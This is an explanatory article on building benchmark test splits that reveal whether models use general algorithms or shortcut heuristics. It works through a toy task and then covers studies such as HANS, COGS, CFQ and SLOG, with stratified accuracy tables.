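# Designing Test Splits That Separate General Algorithms from Partial Heuristics

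## Why one accuracy figure cannot show how a task was solved

Researchers measure what an AI system can do mainly with benchmarks, which are shared collections of questions with known answers. The headline result is usually an aggregate score, which is the system's accuracy (its share of correct answers) over all the questions. This score is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show how a system reached its answers. The system may run a procedure that works on every input of the task, or it may follow a simpler rule that happens to be right on most of the inputs in the test. To find out which, a tester can group the questions by a structural feature and score each group separately, provided the rule fails more often in some groups than in others.

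### Training sets, test sets and random splits

Developers build most current systems by training, in which a program called a model adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Success on those examples proves little, because the model could have memorized them, so developers hold some examples back as a test set. The examples used for training are the training set, and the division is the train-test split. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a custom in which developers may do more or less what they like in training, as long as the model performs well in testing.

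Researchers usually make the split by shuffling all the available examples and dividing them at random. Training and test items then come from the same source, so a structure that is rare in one set is about equally rare in the other. Such a test set is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how language researchers relied on random splits for decades while scores climbed. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. Other researchers then found that some high-scoring models relied on simple rules that failed when the test items came from a different source.

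A random split exposes memorised answers but not a rule that holds by accident throughout the collection, because the rule holds in both the training and test sets.

### A small task with two solutions

Suppose every item in a task is a list of four lines. Each line assigns a digit to a letter, and the answer is always the final value of x. If a letter is assigned more than once, the last assignment counts. For example, the answer to k = 2, x = 7, m = 9, p = 4 is 7.

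A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every input up to a stated size limit. For this task, it reads the lines from the top, records the digit each time a line assigns one to x, and returns the last digit recorded. It works wherever x appears in the list, and on forty lines as well as four, as long as the list fits in the system's memory.

A partial heuristic is a simpler rule that is right on some inputs and wrong or at chance on the rest. One example is "return the first number in the list", which ignores the letters. Given x = 7, k = 2, m = 9, p = 4, it returns 7, which is correct. If k = 2 is moved to the top of the list, it returns 2, which is wrong.

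### The average as a weighted sum

How well the first-number rule scores depends on the sampler, the procedure that generates the test items and so fixes how often x stands on line 1. Some notation makes this exact. A stratum is a group of test items that share a value of one structural feature. In the toy task the feature can be the line on which x stands; elsewhere it might be the number of carries in an addition or the place of a needed fact in a long document. Suppose a test has N items, stratum s contains n_s of them, and the system answers a share a_s of those correctly. The right answers add up to the sum of all the products n_s·a_s, and dividing by N gives the aggregate score:

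A = Σ w_s·a_s, where w_s = n_s / N.

A pooled accuracy combines the system's accuracies a_s with weights w_s that reflect only how the test was sampled. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on labelling grievances in text, notes that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of strata estimates no well-defined quantity unless it is reweighted to a stated population. The same problem arises when failed questions are retried. According to *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), the measured success of a recovery method can depend on the mix of failures it receives (answers cut off by a length limit, unreadable answers, complete but wrong ones) as well as on the method.

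The score of a heuristic is the same sum with two strata. Its coverage, c, is the share of test items on which it gives the right answer because its rule applies. On those items its accuracy is 1. On the remaining share, 1 − c, it is right only by luck, at some rate b. Therefore:

score = c·1 + (1 − c)·b = c + (1 − c)b.

For the toy task, we assume for now that no letter appears twice and that the sampler draws each digit independently from 0 to 9. When x is not on line 1, the first number still matches the right answer one time in ten, so b = 0.1. If the sampler puts x on line 1 in 75% of the items, the first-number rule scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 77.5%. The same rule scores 95.5% if x is on line 1 in 95% of the items, and 32.5% if x is spread evenly over the four lines. The answer format also affects the score. With yes/no questions and guessing where the heuristic doesn't apply, b is about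 one half, so a heuristic with 80% coverage scores about 90%.

Suppose three systems take a test of 1,000 items, 750 of which have x on line 1. The first system follows the first-number rule. The second looks up x correctly, except that on 30% of lists it treats the top line as a heading and skips it. The third also looks up x correctly but makes random errors, which are equally likely on every item.

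| System | x on line 1 | x on lines 2–4 | Aggregate, 75% of items with x on line 1 | Aggregate, x spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-number rule | 100% | 10% | 77.5% | 32.5% |
| Look-up that sometimes skips line 1 | 70% | 100% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Look-up with random slips | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

On the original test, all three get 775 items right. But the first-number rule and the line-skipping look-up have opposite profiles, and changing the sampler moves their scores 60 points apart. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends disaggregated results, reported for each group of items, because an average can hide rare phenomena and the places where a system tends to fail.

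### Separating items

A separating item is one on which the heuristic and the algorithm give different answers. Since the algorithm is always right, the heuristic is wrong on exactly these items, and their share of the test is whatever the heuristic's score lacks:

1 − [c + (1 − c)b] = (1 − c)(1 − b).

With c = 0.75 and b = 0.1, that comes to 22.5%, or 225 items in 1,000. This is fewer than the 250 items with x on a later line because the first number matches by coincidence in 25 of them.

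Only the 225 separating items help show whether a system follows the look-up or the first-number rule. Suppose any system departs from its own procedure 2% of the time. On a list with x at the top, a right answer has a 98% probability under either hypothesis, so it does not change the odds. On a separating item, a system that follows the look-up is right 98% of the time, while one that follows the first-number rule is right at most 2% of the time, when it departs from the rule. One right answer on a separating item therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the look-up by at least 49.

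A perfect aggregate score on the toy test would rule out the first-number rule. But as coverage rises, the rule's error rate falls to a level that ordinary slips could explain. With 99% coverage, the rule scores 99.1%, slightly better than a genuine look-up that errs once in a hundred lists.

Most language models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the right answer, "drive", does not show how a model reached it. The model may have recognised that the car is needed, or it may favour the cautious option whenever such a question comes up. If every question in a test has a hidden requirement like this, choosing the cautious option is always correct.

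Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in pairs. A small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the requirement and reverses the right answer, so the edited version is a separating item. On the edited versions, all ten models wrongly chose the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 got essentially every original version right and ranked first on them, but it ranked fourth when both versions were counted, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. Li and colleagues draw conclusions only about the models' behaviour, not about their internal computation.

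### What a passed test rules out

Suppose a system gets every item right on a toy test where x can appear on any of the four lines. The system can't be using the first-number rule, but it could be using a better heuristic, "return the number on the first line that assigns x", which fails only when a later line assigns x a different digit. If no list in the test assigns x twice, the test has no separating items for this heuristic, and the heuristic would also get a perfect score.

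Adding a few such lists may not be enough if the tester still groups results only by position. If 5% of the lists contain a second assignment, the better heuristic scores about 95% or more in every position stratum, which looks like a sound procedure that makes occasional mistakes. The errors become visible when the tester divides the lists into cells, which are groups of items that share values of several features. Grouping the lists by both the line where x first appears and whether there is a second assignment gives seven cells, because x on line 4 leaves no room for another assignment. The heuristic is perfect in the four cells without a second assignment and scores about 10% in the three cells with one.

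In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A random split cannot distinguish these rules. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons changed corners. Varying the size of the objects would have exposed a pixel-counting rule but not the position rule.

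Equal accuracy doesn't show that two models solve a task the same way, even if they came from the same training process. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that initializes the randomness in training. The models did equally well on held-out data from the same source but diverged on tests of specific behaviours, so one model passing such a test is weak evidence that the others would pass it.

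### Three research traditions

In their work on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well.

Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly combine familiar elements in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a typical test, in which a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" in training must carry out "jump twice and turn left". Researchers in this area deliberately keep the test combinations out of the training set, which makes the test an extrapolation split.

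Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, using prompts, computing budget, tools or further training. It addresses the opposite error, underestimation, which is the concern of the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Results from further training are harder to interpret because the training may bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make this distinction measurable.

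### Inside the model, and between the two extremes

All these tests use a model's answers. In a causal intervention, a researcher instead changes part of the model's internal state and checks whether the output depends on it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* with language models including Llama3-8B. They ran a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They also switched off groups of neurons, the model's small computing units. Each group responded to one pattern, such as an even first number. Accuracy on problems with the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less.

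They found many small rules that each raised the probability of some answers, such as those between 150 and 180. Together, the rules usually made the right answer the most probable. This is neither a stored table nor the column arithmetic taught in schools, so "algorithm" and "heuristic" are the ends of a range. A large enough bag of heuristics could even be right on every input, and would then count as a general algorithm by the definition above, whatever its internal structure.

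One model can also use a general algorithm and partial heuristics at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe language models as a mix of mechanisms of very uneven quality that work in parallel. For example, researchers have located a part of a model that correctly handles the form of a deductive argument, but it can be outweighed by other parts that respond to how plausible the argument's content is.

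Such a mixture affects the scores in a detectable way. If a system runs both the look-up and the first-number rule, and follows the look-up in 60% of the cases where they disagree, it scores 60% on the separating items. Those items make up 22.5% of the test, so its overall accuracy is 1 − 0.225 × 0.4 = 91%. A system that uses only the look-up but fails on 40% of the lists with x lower down would also score 60% on the separating items. The 25 coincidental matches can distinguish the two systems. In these lists x is also lower down, but the first number happens to be the right answer, so the mixed system gets all of them right, while the faulty look-up still gets only about 60%.

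## Sentence inference: a test built around three named heuristics

Trained language models also follow rules like the toy task's first-number rule. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a system judges whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). For years the standard dataset was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 training pairs with hypotheses written by crowdworkers.

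McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were matching words instead of working out what the sentences mean. They named three heuristics in advance and built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around them.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | A pair where this is right | A pair where this is wrong |
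|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

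The heuristics are nested. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run is made up of words from the premise.

All three heuristics do well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The other two are right about 95% of the time. A model may learn little even from the 261 counterexamples, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model can get those right by keeping the heuristic and adding an exception for negation.

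Cases this rare barely affect a model's score on an ordinary test. Researchers usually test models on MNLI with a set of 9,815 pairs. If pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic were as common there as in the training set, there would be six or seven of them, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### Thirty templates

HANS includes many examples of the rare cases. It has ten templates for each of the three heuristics, five where the heuristic is right and five where it is wrong, and 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The template determines the right answer, so nobody has to label the items.

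McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for a right or wrong answer. They chose nouns that make sense as the subject of any of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, like a book reading a student. Every verb whose grammar matters to the answer appears at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires. Items for a broad heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so the three sets can give different results. Because "contradiction" and "neutral" were hard to tell apart in many of these pairs, HANS merges them into "non-entailment", which makes chance accuracy 50%.

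### The gap between the two tests

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a tree showing each sentence's grammatical structure. BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text, was among the best on MNLI at the time. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the HANS figures for overlap, subsequence and constituent, in that order.

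| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

On HANS, BERT is nearly always right where the heuristics give the correct answer and nearly always wrong where they don't, which averages to about 55%. Random guessing would give a similar average, but it would score about 50% in every stratum.

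A model that answered "entailment" to everything would score much the same on HANS as one that used the heuristics, because every hypothesis there repeats words from its premise. The MNLI scores rule that out, since such a model would get only about a third of MNLI right. But the heuristics can't explain BERT's 84% on MNLI, because by the counts above they apply to only about 0.6% of the training pairs. BERT must get most of MNLI right in some other way, perhaps with looser cues of the same kind. HANS shows how BERT behaves when the words overlap completely.

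BERT's accuracy also varied between templates. It scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Other researchers had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to MNLI, which did too little to make the model use the grammatical information it already had.

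Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of the items, well below the 92% that other researchers reported for MNLI, although three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly, with 75% accuracy where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it wasn't. This pattern resembles that of the look-up with random slips in the toy example and is very different from BERT's.

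### A hundred runs of the same training

The BERT figures above come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the training 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer that picks the label. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average.

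On the HANS items that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so the 0% in the first study was low by chance. Accuracy varied less on the items that contradict the other two heuristics, with no run exceeding 14% for subsequence or 24% for constituent.

As in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, runs with nearly equal ordinary scores differed greatly. Even the best run was only slightly above chance on the contradicting overlap items, so these models differ in how strongly they follow the heuristic, but none is close to a general algorithm.

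There is some evidence that the models differ in kind as well as degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a 2022 result by Juneja and colleagues, who divided the 100 models by their score on the overlap items. The better and worse models lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. This means that if the internal numbers of a model in one group are gradually changed into those of a model in the other, some of the models in between fit the training task worse than either.

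### How later models did

Larger models did better, but overall scores make the improvement hard to interpret. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave a version of GPT-3 sixteen MNLI examples in its prompt and measured 75.3% on HANS. A larger BERT trained on MNLI scored 71.4%, and RoBERTa, a model of similar design, scored 77.1%. Si and colleagues emphasise that GPT-3 had the smallest drop from MNLI to HANS, at 2.3 points against 12.0 for RoBERTa. But the drop was smaller mainly because GPT-3 did worse on MNLI (77.6% against 89.1%), and subtracting the scores is questionable because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. A model that was always correct where the heuristics are right and guessed where they are wrong would also score 75% overall.

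*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports separate scores for each heuristic, both where it is right and where it is wrong. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 96% to 97% where the heuristics are right. Where they are wrong, it scored 100% on overlap items, 73.5% on subsequence items and 80% on constituent items, which is much better than BERT but still weak on the last two. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 96%, 74% and 76% on the same three sets, but only 49% to 58% where the heuristics are right. Much of its apparent success came from a tendency to answer "not entailed". A tester who scored only the half of HANS where the heuristics are wrong would miss this.

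Scores also depended on the prompt. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored between 35% and 54% on the contradicting items. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, its scores on those items fell below 4% for all three heuristics, and its scores on the supporting items rose to nearly 100%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite effect for Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained as chatbots, which did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with them. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Madaan and colleagues seem to have drawn theirs from each benchmark's own data, so the prompts would have included some HANS items.

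All of these models are now several generations old, but small models still struggle with HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 52% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters.

### Hiding part of the input

Unlike a test such as HANS, a partial-input baseline doesn't require anyone to guess which rule a model might follow. The tester removes an essential part of the input and measures how well the model scores without it. In language inference, this usually means hiding the premise. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so any score above chance must come from cues in the hypothesis alone, such as the word "not", which crowdworkers often used when writing contradictions. In 2018, two research groups found that models given only the hypothesis scored far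 above chance on standard datasets.

Such a result proves that a partial heuristic with at least that score exists, but not that a model given the whole input relies on it. The method also misses cues that depend on both sentences. Word overlap can't be measured without the premise, so a hypothesis-only baseline would not have revealed the heuristics in HANS.

The same idea works for multiple-choice benchmarks, where testers hide the question and show only the answer choices. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can then answer correctly in two ways. If the choices are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, the model may pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling. They regard only the first as a harmful shortcut. They had three models answer from the choices and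 then guess the hidden question, and they flagged an item if the answer was right but the guessed question was wrong.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The correction may be too generous, because the models guessed the question after choosing an answer, and a correct guess doesn't show that they used the guessed question to choose. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels on only 82% of a validation sample.

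Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the complete questions from 12 benchmarks. Averaged over benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. If the models had been relying on these shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the flagged items. But the two groups were not matched in difficulty, so the flagged items may have been harder for other reasons.

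### Clean and leaky court cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) combines a split by strata with a partial-input baseline. Its models predict whether a claim before the UK Employment Tribunal will win, lose or end in some other way. The input is a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, but the summaries come from judgments written after the decision, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. Legal experts read the 1,128 test claims and marked 289 as leaky. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception used only single words, so it couldn't recognise such phrases.

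Watson and colleagues then examined a simple model that uses 5,000 three-word phrases, 200 of which a language model had marked as revealing the outcome. They report macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives the three outcomes equal weight.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, the 200 removed from the test | 60.85 |
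| The 200 removed from both training and test | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases alone are enough to outscore law PhD students, who saw the same summaries and scored about 51. Yet a model retrained without these phrases scores almost as well as before. Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text contains genuine legal signal. That is plausible, but the marking was too noisy to establish it, and the retrained model may be using giveaway phrases that nobody marked. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with one legal expert 67% of the time and with the other 53%, while the experts agreed with each other 73% of the time. One of the marked phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to name a type of claim more than a result.

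### Heuristics that nobody has named

Tests like HANS catch only the heuristics that somebody thought of, as the toy task showed, and the tribunal study has the same limitation. No list of heuristics is ever complete, though researchers can extend it and have done so for other tasks, with statistical features of logic problems and distractors in arithmetic word problems.

The search for candidates can be partly automated. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model unlabelled training examples and have it propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any input. They keep the patterns statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier still favours that label on the pattern's separating items, which are examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is different.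 Finally, another language model edits the pattern out of the text without changing the right answer, and they measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

On MNLI this produced ten patterns, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The one pattern that neither model used was strongly associated with "contradiction" (an odds ratio of about 10), so a cue's presence in the data does not show that a model relies on it.

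Rediscovering word overlap is weak evidence that the method can find unknown heuristics, because the language model that proposed the patterns was probably trained on text about word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that the method can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a program, such as topic or style. A partial-input baseline can detect some of those without anyone naming them, if the cue is in the part of the input that is kept.

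### Learning the templates

A second objection is that a model can learn to pass HANS by training on its templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new items from the same thirty templates to the MNLI training set. BERT then scored about 100% in all six strata of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed. BERT may have stopped using the heuristics, or it may have memorised the thirty templates.

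To find out, they repeated the training with six templates held back at a time and tested the models on those six. Some of what BERT had learned carried over. On pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", accuracy rose from 8% to 84%, although BERT had seen no such pairs in training. But BERT failed on passive sentences. HANS has one passive template where the answer is "entailment" and one where it isn't, and BERT scored 0% on whichever was missing from training. It had apparently replaced the old heuristic with a new one, giving every passive premise the one label it had seen with passives.

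They also tested BERT on another research group's sentences, which compare two things and use different vocabulary from HANS. On the pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

A high HANS score is therefore good evidence against the three heuristics only if the model hasn't trained on the templates. HANS has been public since 2019, so models that learn from web text may have seen them. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two of their own models and found almost no HANS items. However, they searched for matching runs of eight words, which would miss new sentences generated from the same templates.

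## Sentence meaning: keeping whole structures out of the training data

McCoy and colleagues used a small extrapolation split when they trained BERT on some HANS templates and tested it on others. Such a split can expose heuristics that nobody has named, because a rule that merely fits the training sentences may well fail on a new structure. A procedure that works out the meaning of a sentence from its parts should still succeed, as long as the training data contain all the parts.

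Researchers often build these splits for semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a logical form, which is a formula that records who did what to whom. A small grammar can generate both the sentences and their correct formulas, so the tester controls which structures appear in training. In COGS, a benchmark described below, the logical form of "The cake on the table burned" is

`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

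The star stands for "the", "nmod.on" indicates that the cake is on the table, and "theme" marks the thing that burned. Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. Guessing almost never produces a whole correct formula, so a heuristic scores close to zero where its rule doesn't apply.

### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN in 2018. It pairs commands such as "turn left twice and jump" with sequences of actions (LTURN LTURN JUMP). In one split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need more.

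*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applied the idea to English sentences. Its test set has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen are lexical: a familiar word takes a role it never had in training, as when a name that was always a subject becomes an object. The other three are structural. Two nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence does. In the third, a phrase like "the cake on the table", which is always an object in training, becomes the subject.

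T5, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text, scores 83% on COGS. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that T5 scores 97% on the lexical combinations but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. The overall score is still high because 18 of the 21 types are lexical.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

A split by length tests one hand-picked feature. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues looked for a more general measure in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They call the grammar rules that generate an example its "atoms" and the combinations of those rules its "compounds". In a good split, the training and test sets use the same atoms about equally often but combine them differently. For instance, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced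 Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

To measure the difference, let p be the share of one atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^a · q^(1−a),

where the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. D is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set a to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets alike, and they allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02. For compounds they set a to 0.1, which makes D depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

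An example with three compounds, X, Y and Z, shows the effect of this choice. They make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the test set, which stays the same throughout.

| Training shares of X, Y, Z | D with a = 0.1 | D with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

In the first row, Z adds nothing to the sum, because 0 to any positive power is 0. X and Y each add 0.5^0.1 × 0.2^0.9 = 0.219, so D = 1 − 0.438 = 0.56. In the second row, Z adds 0.02^0.1 × 0.6^0.9 = 0.427, and D drops to 0.14. A few training examples of Z are enough to make the split much easier by this measure. (The full method also gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside a larger one.)

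A maximum compound divergence split makes D for compounds as large as possible while keeping D for atoms within its limit. The algorithm starts with two empty sets and adds examples to one or the other, each time choosing an example that keeps both divergences close to their targets.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, their set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query. Three neural networks trained from scratch scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on maximum divergence splits of the same size. On SCAN, accuracy fell from about 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%.

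Divergence measures how unfamiliar the test is, but not which structures a model gets wrong. Two splits with equal divergence can also differ a lot in difficulty. The networks scored 29% to 37% on the first of the three CFQ splits, so they must have averaged below 15% on the other two. To see which structures fail, the tester has to go back to named strata.

### Seventeen withheld structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS with a test of 17 structural categories in four groups, with 1,000 items per category. The training set has 32,755 examples.

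- **Recursion depth.** Training sentences nest a construction up to two levels deep, or exactly four. Test sentences have three levels, or five to twelve. The three constructions are prepositional phrases, clauses with "that", and centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another.
- **Modifier position.** In training, prepositional phrases and relative clauses modify only direct objects, or nouns that stand alone without a sentence. In the test they modify subjects and indirect objects.
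- **Extraction position.** Training has relative clauses and questions about subjects and direct objects, and the test has them about indirect objects.
- **Questions.** Training has simple questions such as "Who saw the cat?" The test has questions with other verbs or more complex structures.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several training runs. AM-Parser uses a neural network to give each word a type, and hand-written rules then combine the types into a formula. The last column gives results for a parser of similar design from Wei (2026), *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*. Its types also record which side of a verb its subject and object are on.

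| Withheld structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| "That" clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 18.8 |
| "That" clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 17.7 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 80.6 |
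| "Max gave a fish to a cat on a table" | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 97.6 |
| "The cake on the table burned" | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 |
| "Max gave a fish to a cat that ran" | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| "The cat that froze smiled" | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| "Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 71.4 |
| "Who wanted to sleep?" | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 77.8 |
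| "Who was helped by Emma?" | 100.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 96.3 |
| "What did the cat on a table see?" | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 | 73.9 |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| **All 17** | **40.6** | **40.1** | **70.8** | **75.9** |

On an ordinary test set drawn from the same source as the training data, the first three systems all scored above 99%.

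T5 and LLaMA, a language model from Meta, are almost tied on SLOG overall, but they do well on different categories. On the five question categories (the last five rows), T5 averages 72% and LLaMA 28%. LLaMA leads in the other three groups, by 7 points on depth, 23 on modifier position and 38 on extraction position. The tie depends on how many categories each group has. If the four groups counted equally, LLaMA would lead 40% to 34%.

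### Two parsers five points apart

Wei's parser scores 75.9%, compared with 70.8% for AM-Parser. It averages 29.9 points higher than AM-Parser on the four modifier categories and the relative clause about an indirect object, but 31.9 points lower on the six depth categories. Wei predicted gains where word order matters and argues that the recorded direction explains them.

Both averages depend heavily on a few rows. The relative clause about an indirect object contributes a gain of 96.9 points, and without it the average gain is 13 points. Wei's knowledge of the test also helps most on that row, because Wei added a special type for such relative clauses. The loss comes mainly from "that" clauses, where Wei's parser scores about 82 points lower at both depths. On the other four depth categories, it scores only 7 points lower on average. Wei acknowledges that the two parsers differ in their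 training and in how they produce the formula, and that direction can't be removed from the new parser to test its effect.

Accuracy on some structures varied widely between training runs. Wei's parser averaged 18.8% on "that" clauses of depth 3 with a standard deviation of 34 points, which suggests that most runs failed almost completely and a few did well. AM-Parser's accuracy on some questions ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed. But more training would not improve its 0% on "What did Emma say that the cat found?", because the version that Li and colleagues tested can't build structures with crossing links, which this question requires.

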